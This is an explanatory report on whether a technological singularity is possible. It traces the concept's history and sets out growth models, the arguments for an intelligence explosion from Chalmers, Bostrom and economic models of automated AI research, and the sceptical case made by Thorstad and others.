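# Is the technological singularity possible? The concept, and the physical, economic and cultural limits on it

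## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which self-improving machines make technology advance without bound, or so fast that human life changes in ways no one can predict. Most versions of the idea depend on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. People build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is good at designing AI, that system helps to build a better one, and the better one does more of the work on its own successor. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this loop would accelerate without limit, fade out, or level off after raising technology to a much higher level. The debate is hard to settle partly because they have used "singularity" for several different predictions.

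The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that hides whatever lies behind it. Writers on technology have borrowed both the idea of an infinite quantity and the idea of a horizon that nobody can see past.

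### History of the word

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology, which made history appear to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. He gave the subject one sentence, did not say which of them had used the word, and did not mention intelligent machines.

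The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000, and he expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, a technology that has since become central to AI. His argument implies that machines would keep improving but not how fast or how far, and later authors have given very different answers to both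 questions.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machines more intelligent than humans. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. He argued that progress would speed up once such minds drove it. He compared the change to the rise of humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads, while natural selection has to try everything out in the world.

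Vinge's lasting contribution was to argue that people cannot predict what a much more intelligent mind will do, so their models of the future fail at the point where such minds take over. He had noticed the problem in science fiction, his own field, where writers who extrapolated carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future". He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and suspected that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress.

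The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a wide public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The book puts the date at 2045. Kurzweil's singularity grows out of a long exponential trend, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, and it ends with people merging with their machines. He extrapolated this trend to predict dates, whereas Vinge thought the singularity would block our view of what came after it. Kurzweil also wrote, "From a strictly mathematical perspective, the growth rates will still be finite", a point his critics sometimes miss. The change would merely look like a sudden break to people who had not enhanced their brains.

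### Three claims under one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature and noted that many writers mixed them. Most of the nine amount to one of three claims: some quantity becomes infinite, events become unpredictable, or change becomes very fast.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | Content | Proponents he names | Kind of claim |
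|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Kurzweil, John Smart | Very fast change |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Flake | Very fast change |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Very fast change |
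| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute | An event |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge cannot foresee what follows | Vinge | Unpredictability |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | An event |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West | Very fast change, then a break |
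| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is its steepest moment | Extropian FAQ, Modis | Very fast change |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress somewhere reaches infinity in finite time | "Few, if any" | An infinite quantity |

Superintelligence and the phase transition don't fit this sorting well, because each refers to an event without specifying the pace of change. Sandberg describes a case in which machine ability rises in a straight line and passes a fixed human level, so superintelligence arrives without any acceleration.

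The claims can also conflict, as Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He separated three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Their mild forms support each other, but their strong forms conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing hardware about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to 2099. The forecaster is then assuming that the new minds will not speed up the trend and that people can still predict what happens after those minds appear.

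Hardly anyone claims that a quantity such as machine intelligence or output will become infinite at a finite date, so this report gives that claim its own name, pure singularity. Sandberg's one possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory has the universe reach an infinite information state as it finally collapses. Even Yudkowsky's strong version of the intelligence explosion, which he likens to a nuclear chain reaction, continues only until it reaches physical limits. It is an example of bounded acceleration, in which progress speeds up greatly and then levels off at some limit. An argument that nothing physical can be infinite therefore rules out a pure singularity but not bounded acceleration. Sandberg regretted that the word "singularity" had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

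### Four kinds of growth

One number in one equation separates fast growth from infinite growth:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the quantity that grows, and dx/dt is the amount it gains per year. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures feedback, meaning how strongly the existing stock of x helps make more of it. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1). The shape of the curve depends on how that rate changes as x rises.

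When p = 0, x gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. For any p below 1, x keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls as it gets larger. When p = 1, the percentage rate stays at k, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with x. This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Take p = 2, k = 0.1 a year and x = 1 at the start. Rearranging the equation gives dx/x² = 0.1 dt, and integrating from the starting value gives

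x = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

So x is 2 at year 5, 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and infinite at year 10. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Much weaker feedback would also make x infinite, but later. With the same k and the same start, x becomes infinite after 1/(0.1·(p − 1)) years, which is a century for p = 1.1 and a thousand years for p = 1.01.

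Logistic growth needs one more term, for a ceiling K:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. With k = 0.1, a starting value of 1 and a logistic ceiling of 100, the curves compare as follows.

| Curve | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
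| Linear (p = 0) | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 6 | 11 |
| Slowing (p = 0.5) | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Logistic (ceiling 100) | 1.64 | 2.42 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 60 | 99.6 |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | no value | no value |

The word "accelerating" does not clearly distinguish p = 1 from higher values. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth accelerates when measured by the amount added each year, but not when measured by percentage growth, the usual measure. Exponential growth can also be too slow for an explosion. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most authors who model an intelligence explosion have therefore chosen a faster curve, commonly a hyperbola. In a model Thorstad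 cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

A modeller can use such a curve without believing that growth will actually become infinite. Sandberg compares it with the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark the limits of where those theories apply. He thinks that a growth model that goes to infinity at some date probably means either that the regime changes near that date or that the model left out some factor. The model may still fit the years before then.

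The logistic curve causes a more practical problem, because no one can distinguish it from an exponential using early data alone. At year 10 in the table, the logistic curve is at 2.67 and the exponential at 2.72, a gap of less than 2 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the logistic figure is 2.71, so someone with only the first ten years of figures could not say whether x would stop at 100, stop at 1,000 or never stop. In the early years, the percentage gap between the curves is roughly equal to the share of the ceiling already reached, so the ceiling shows in the data only once growth has come a fair way towards it. At year 46, the logistic curve is at 50, halfway to its ceiling, and the exponential is at 99.

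Over a short enough span, linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth look much alike. After one year, the three curves are at 1.100, 1.105 and 1.111. Kurzweil says this is why people underestimate exponential change, since they assume the pace they have just lived through will continue. It is also a reason not to assume that an exponential trend will last. In the twentieth century, world population grew so fast that a 1960 model forecast it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth then slowed.

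### The word and the debate in December 2026

Several heads of technology companies have said that the singularity has already begun. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that the world had entered it, and the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors the same in August, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", according to Kahn (2026) in *Welcome to the singularity*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), but in December he said humanity was only "on the eve" of it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, observed that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, which presumably explains how Altman could make both statements.

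Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the clearest definition among these recent statements. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses the word to mean that AI drastically speeds up science and technology, until people find it hard to keep up. This definition describes very fast change and doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

According to Clark, AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of professional engineers. They also contribute to their own development, and people have begun to measure the effect on the pace of research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that one of its models had generated on more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous in the field.

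Some people think a singularity is possible because recursive self-improvement could quickly take machines far beyond human ability. Sceptics such as Thorstad don't see enough reason to expect such growth in ability to last. Others expect either a limited acceleration or a gradual change that takes decades to work through the economy.

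## The case that a singularity can happen

Good's 1965 argument was only a few sentences long, and its supporters have since tried to lay it out in steps that critics can examine. Most of them defend an intelligence explosion that is large and fast but finite.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, his argument runs:

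1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

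Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine that obeys physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, which lets him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

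The second premise depends on how people build AI. Simulating a brain more accurately only gives a more faithful copy of that brain, so this method might stop at the human level. Machine learning, by contrast, is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

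The third premise is a more exact form of Good's argument. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The forty-ninth generation would be the first to exceed a hundred times human intelligence. This requires every increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

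The thesis could fail through diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Machines would improve forever, but the total gain would be only about 21 per cent.

Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, since Turing drew on the work of many other people and a single comparison can't show that the pattern would continue for dozens of generations. However, Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Thorstad argues that neither this defence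 nor Bostrom's overcomes the reasons for doubt.

The argument also doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. Chalmers restates it using any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. If better programmers can build even better ones, programming ability will explode, and so will other abilities that rise with it. He finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, and accepts that nobody knows how closely the abilities are linked. He thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle, since people or machines may decide not to build the next generation.

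### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses this formula:

dI/dt = O/R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, points out that the formula is true by definition. The argument therefore depends on how O and R would change.

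Bostrom expects O to rise, first because AI near the human level would attract more money and researchers, and later because the system would reach what he calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He thinks R might stay low or fall, because one missing insight could lead to a great deal of progress, a machine could learn quickly by reading the internet, and its owners could buy more hardware. He concludes that the step would probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't exclude decades or centuries.

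Simple algebra shows that much depends on R. If O is proportional to I after the crossover, a system twice as intelligent puts in twice as much effort.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| falls in proportion (R = 1/I) | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date |
| stays the same | Exponential |
| rises in proportion (R = I) | Linear |

Bostrom's formula therefore leaves open how quickly the work gets harder as the machine gets better, as the proportionality thesis does. His reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are open to doubt. One participant in the guide's discussion objected that developers would probably have used up the cheap hardware and the internet's text before their systems reached the human level. Language model developers did train their systems on much of the public internet long before those systems could do research, so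 that shortcut has largely gone.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks diminishing returns affect each technology separately but not technology as a whole. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off as it approaches its limits. As progress slows, researchers and investors have more reason to look for a replacement, and a new technology takes over with its own S-curve. He argues that the successive curves together form one long exponential.

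Kurzweil's main example is computing. The amount of computation a given sum could buy rose exponentially through the twentieth century, as machines moved from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these stages. He explains the pattern by saying that people use the best tools of each stage to create the next, and that more useful tools attract more research money.

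The history of computing shows that the field can keep advancing after one technology reaches its limit. But computing has changed technologies only four times, and there is no guarantee that a successor will always be ready. The law is also no reason to think that successive technologies could exceed limits that apply to every possible computer.

### The long-run growth of the world economy

Economic records go back much further. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 of gross world product, the value of everything produced in a year. In 1990 dollars, output rose from $1.6 billion, or $400 each for four million people, to $73.6 trillion. The economy grew faster, on average, as it got bigger, so a hyperbola fits the figures far better than an exponential. Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of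 2046 and infinity in 2047. In the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p, these figures imply that p is about 1.56, which means that each doubling of world output raised its percentage growth rate by nearly half.

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman built a second model with random shocks. He hoped it would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, the model gave odds of 1 in 10^69 that output would never become infinite. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

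Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman doesn't believe its forecast. He calls infinite output an impossible future and treats the model's good fit as a paradox. The model also fits the last two centuries poorly. It underestimated growth during the industrial revolution, and its predictions since 1990 have been too high, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implied. Roodman also recalls the 1960 forecast that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date apparently chosen as a joke. Population growth soon departed from that forecast. It peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

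In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated output with three separate exponential modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he estimated that output now doubles about every 15 years, some 60 times faster than under farming. He thought the doubling time was still falling towards six years, which would make growth 150 times faster than under farming. If another mode brought a further jump of that size, the world economy would double every two weeks.

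Hanson wrote that his figures "weakly suggest" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days, which he later changed to weeks. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his two conditions for the forecast, that growth really does come in such modes and that the next transition resembles the earlier ones. His three modes have only two transitions between them, which is very little to extrapolate from. His curve also never reaches infinity, because growth within each mode is exponential.

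The figures for early history are too rough to show which shape is right. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, the developer of one statistical model conceded that, with data this bad, advanced mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal debate.

The cause of the acceleration matters more for AI than the exact curve. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, explained the cause in a report on explosive growth, which it defined as growth of more than 30 per cent a year. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output allowed the population to grow, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Capital and technology kept accumulating, but growth stopped accelerating because the number of workers didn't rise to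 match. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more machines that do the work of people. The long period of steady growth in rich countries therefore doesn't prove that growth can't accelerate again.

### A model of research sectors that feed each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong such a loop would have to be. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With human researchers, such a model gives steady growth only while the number of researchers keeps rising. The paper then adds AI that takes over some of the research in several sectors where progress in one helps the others.

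A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose each doubling of total research effort doubles the quality of software r times. The faster ideas get harder to find, the lower r is. Once AI does all the software research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or faster ones. If r is 0.7, one doubling of effort leads to only 0.7 of a further doubling, so growth slows. If r is 1.2, it leads to 1.2 further doublings, so growth speeds up.

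The model can also include a second sector, chip technology, with an r of 0.5. Better chips increase the research effort too, since they can run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research in both sectors, one doubling of effort leads to 0.7 of a further doubling through software and 0.5 through chips. The total is 1.2, so the two sectors can keep accelerating together, although neither could alone.

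Partial automation also helps. Suppose that software has an r of 0.9, just below the threshold of 1, and that AI does only 5 per cent of the research in a chip sector where r is 4. The chip sector then adds about 5 per cent of 4, or 0.2, which raises the total to 1.1. This calculation assumes that AI and human work can substitute for each other fairly well.

Davidson and colleagues model two feedback loops. In the technological loop, sectors help one another, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising.

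They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. It produced a singularity within six years when AI did all the software research and automation in the other sectors was just 5 per cent. As with the infinite curves that Sandberg discussed, the singularity here is best taken as the point where the model stops applying.

The result depends on assumptions that may not hold. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it can't show whether or when that will happen. A model based on recent trends may also underestimate how hard ideas will be to find once researchers have made the easy improvements. If only people can do some essential tasks, those tasks will become bottlenecks that hold back everything else, however good AI becomes at the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over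 the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding because the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

### The odds for each loop

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how likely three real feedback loops are to keep accelerating. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might change as AI becomes more advanced, calls the work a rough note. The note draws on mathematics by Halperin and Houlden, who developed the growth model with two others, so it isn't independent support for that model. It also uses r for the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles.

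| Loop | What AI would do | Estimate of r | Odds that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and other software for AI | Around 1, perhaps slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and better ways to make them | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Run the robots that build chip factories | Above 1 | About 80% |

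The software loop gets even odds because the plausible values of r, from about 0.5 to 2, lie on both sides of 1. This loop could move fastest because it needs no new factories. It could produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as chips and human researchers stay fixed. AI researchers might run short of computing power for their experiments, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could continue to do so.

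For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical r of about 5 and reduces it to 3, because human thinking accounts for perhaps 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research. It then doubles the figure to 6, since better chips can both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones, and lowers it to about 4 to allow for good ideas running out. An r of 4 would be well above the threshold, but Forethought puts the odds at only 65 per cent, partly because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

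The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, which already gives an r of 1. Any improvement in robot technology raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but innovation has more than made up for past shortages.

Forethought adds the r values together when several loops run at once, as in the two-sector example. It gives software and chip technology a 75 per cent chance of accelerating together, and all three loops a chance of about 90 per cent. The three estimates are linked, however, because all the loops will be weak if extra intelligence turns out to be of little use in research. The odds also leave out regulation and culture, so Forethought's overall estimate would be lower.

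These are the odds that progress would speed up, not estimates of how fast it would be. A feedback loop that depends on building factories could accelerate for years and still be slow compared with software.

The first stage of the software loop has already begun. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose most of the research goals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, but it also says that AI can't yet design its own successor without human help, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

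### Replies to the usual bottlenecks

Supporters have also answered more specific objections. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) and his fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel go through Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. They assume a machine that understands its own design and can do AI research as well as the best people. They define an explosion as a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, and would still call it an explosion if it took a century.

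They expected money to be the easiest problem to solve. AI research of this kind attracted little investment in 2011, but they predicted that a working prototype would lead companies and governments to invest, each afraid that a rival would succeed first. Investment has risen enormously since then.

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that if AI software proves too complex for the machine to improve, it could develop faster hardware instead. A human expert takes decades to train, but the owners of one expert machine could copy it and have a whole team at once. They accept that copies would be scarce at first if each needed a supercomputer, so the intelligence explosion would start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper.

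They think limits on communication, including the speed of light, would matter only later. Brain cells exchange signals roughly once every millisecond, and electronic parts are far faster. A machine organised like a brain could therefore think perhaps a thousand times faster before these limits became serious.

The objection that experiments are slow is harder to dismiss. A crystal takes time to grow, however clever the researcher. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that laboratories complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about how slow nature is. They argue that with twice as many scientists, some would surely find quicker ways to do experiments, and that it would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of talent just as experiments reached their maximum speed.

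This reply makes it likely that experiments could go faster, but it doesn't show that they could go a thousand times faster. The two authors admit that nobody can know in advance where the limit lies. Their example is a machine that goes from school physics to relativity in a day. Relativity is a favourable case, because Einstein worked mainly by thinking about results that other people already had. A new medicine needs trials on patients, which take time however quickly someone comes up with the idea for the drug.

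Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing much more code, because the human reviewers couldn't keep up. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the whole. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and removing such obstacles, and automated review already catches some of the bugs. The outcome in the model by Davidson and colleagues also depends on whether automation advances fast enough to overcome the limits set by the remaining human tasks.

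### Why supporters expect it to stop

The simplest route to a pure singularity combines rising intelligence with rising speed. Chalmers imagines machines that each need two years of their own working time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. He adds that the known laws of physics rule this out, and that a finite supply of energy would be enough to stop it. He still thinks machines could far exceed human ability, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

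Most current supporters take a similar view, so they defend bounded acceleration. Forethought describes accelerating growth as always one part of an S-curve. As a technology approaches its physical limits, further improvements become so hard that r falls below 1, and growth then slows and finally stops. Loosemore and Goertzel don't rule out progress beyond 1,000 times human intelligence, but they think nobody can say anything sensible about it yet.

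The levelling off could also come early. Anthropic accepts that the trends it reports may be S-curves, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely, as it has not yet seen the curves bend. Even if AI learns to build its own successors, the company expects the change to reach most people more slowly than it reaches the laboratory. It would still take decades to learn the effects of taking a drug for decades, and countries would still hold elections on the dates set by their constitutions.

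## The case against expecting a singularity

Supporters and sceptics agree that growth in machine intelligence would have to stop at some point, but sceptics doubt that it would last long enough to take machines far beyond people. Thorstad has set out this sceptical view in detail, starting with what a believer in the singularity has to claim. Some quantity must grow at an accelerating rate, and he takes it to be the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. This growth must continue until it causes a break in human history, after which people's future depends on machines that are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than they are.

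Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the growth a singularity would require. He doesn't claim that a singularity is physically impossible. For the sake of argument, he also accepts that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may come close to the human level, though other critics reject both ideas.

It is easy to underestimate how fast intelligence would have to grow to produce a singularity. At 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, intelligence reaches infinity at 18 months. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and the next nine, which complete a roughly thousandfold rise, together take little more than ten months.

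Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that a singularity will happen. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and scarce resources and physical laws limit machines. He also argues that supporters of the idea carry a heavy burden of proof, and that the performance of computers has risen far more slowly than their computing power.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before considering the specific evidence for it. Fast growth often doesn't last. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Supporters therefore need strong reasons to think that growth in intelligence will stay fast across several orders of magnitude. Showing that such growth is possible,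 or that it has begun, isn't enough.

One reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, replied that the claim looks less extraordinary beside the history of the world economy. Roodman's hyperbola fits thousands of years of output, and if that pattern roughly continued, a huge rise in machine intelligence would not be surprising. This lowers the burden of proof, because growth in Roodman's figures sped up even as output increased more than 10,000-fold. But recent growth has fallen below the curve, and Roodman doesn't believe its forecast.

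Another reader asked why the growth had to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. A defender of the paper answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader thought the break would come as soon as people were no longer the most intelligent agents and had lost control of their future.

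How much supporters have to prove depends on who is right about this. A critic of Thorstad separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one in *Rebooting the singularity*, a post about a paper the critic wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought. The two co-authors think the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's demand is very hard to meet for superintelligence as Chalmers defines it, but it has much less force against a prediction that AI will overtake people and speed up research for some years.

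Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, sets a far higher standard of proof. She argues in a video that nobody can state exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build something more intelligent than people, since anyone who could would already have built it. She concludes that there is no basis for predicting such machines by 2030 and no rational reason to worry about them.

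In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026), a colleague at the same institute, replied that Hattiangadi's argument would rule out every technology that doesn't yet exist. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström adds that, by Hattiangadi's standard, Szilard and Albert Einstein had no rational basis for the letter about nuclear weapons that they sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Economists would also have no rational basis for forecasting growth, since most growth comes from new technology.

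The 1939 example is weaker than the one from 1933, because by then physicists had split uranium and could name the process a bomb would use. But Hattiangadi's argument also fails because developers of machine learning systems choose a training method, and the training produces abilities that nobody programmed step by step. OpenAI didn't have to know how to prove a theorem before its model could prove it. Her point does justify caution about dates, since a forecaster who can't say what is missing has little basis for choosing 2030 over 2040.

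### Computing power and performance

Thorstad bases his argument about slow performance gains on Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which collects records of computing power and performance in five fields. In each field, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains in performance.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
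|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | Three-day forecasts improve by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | Predicted shapes score 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| Oil exploration (BP) | The success rate of drilling rises by 43 percentage points |

Chess shows most clearly why progress takes so much computing power. A program looks ahead by examining possible moves and the replies to them. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. Chess programs are rated on the Elo system, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power they used rose about a hundred-million-fold, while their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year.

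Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. He finds this implausible, and asks anyone who believes it to explain what "intelligence" means here and why it would bring a matching ability to design AI. He concludes that intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

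The choice of measures weakens this argument. A drilling success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, the protein score stops at 100, and the error in a forecast can't fall below zero, so none of these could improve exponentially for long. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they are logarithmic, so each gain of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. In the chess records, ten times the computing power brings 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Measured by those odds, exponential growth in computing power has produced exponential growth in performance.

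*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same point against people who believe in a singularity. Exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale, so either side can choose a scale that supports its view.

Thorstad is still right that performance rises less than in proportion to computing power, since ten times the power brings only four times the odds. But his conclusion about exponential growth doesn't follow. If intelligence rose with the square root of the number of transistors, it would still have grown exponentially between 1972 and 2022, by about 5,700-fold, doubling every four years while the number of transistors doubled every two. His conclusion holds only if each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, in which case the 25 doublings in that period would have added 25 equal steps.

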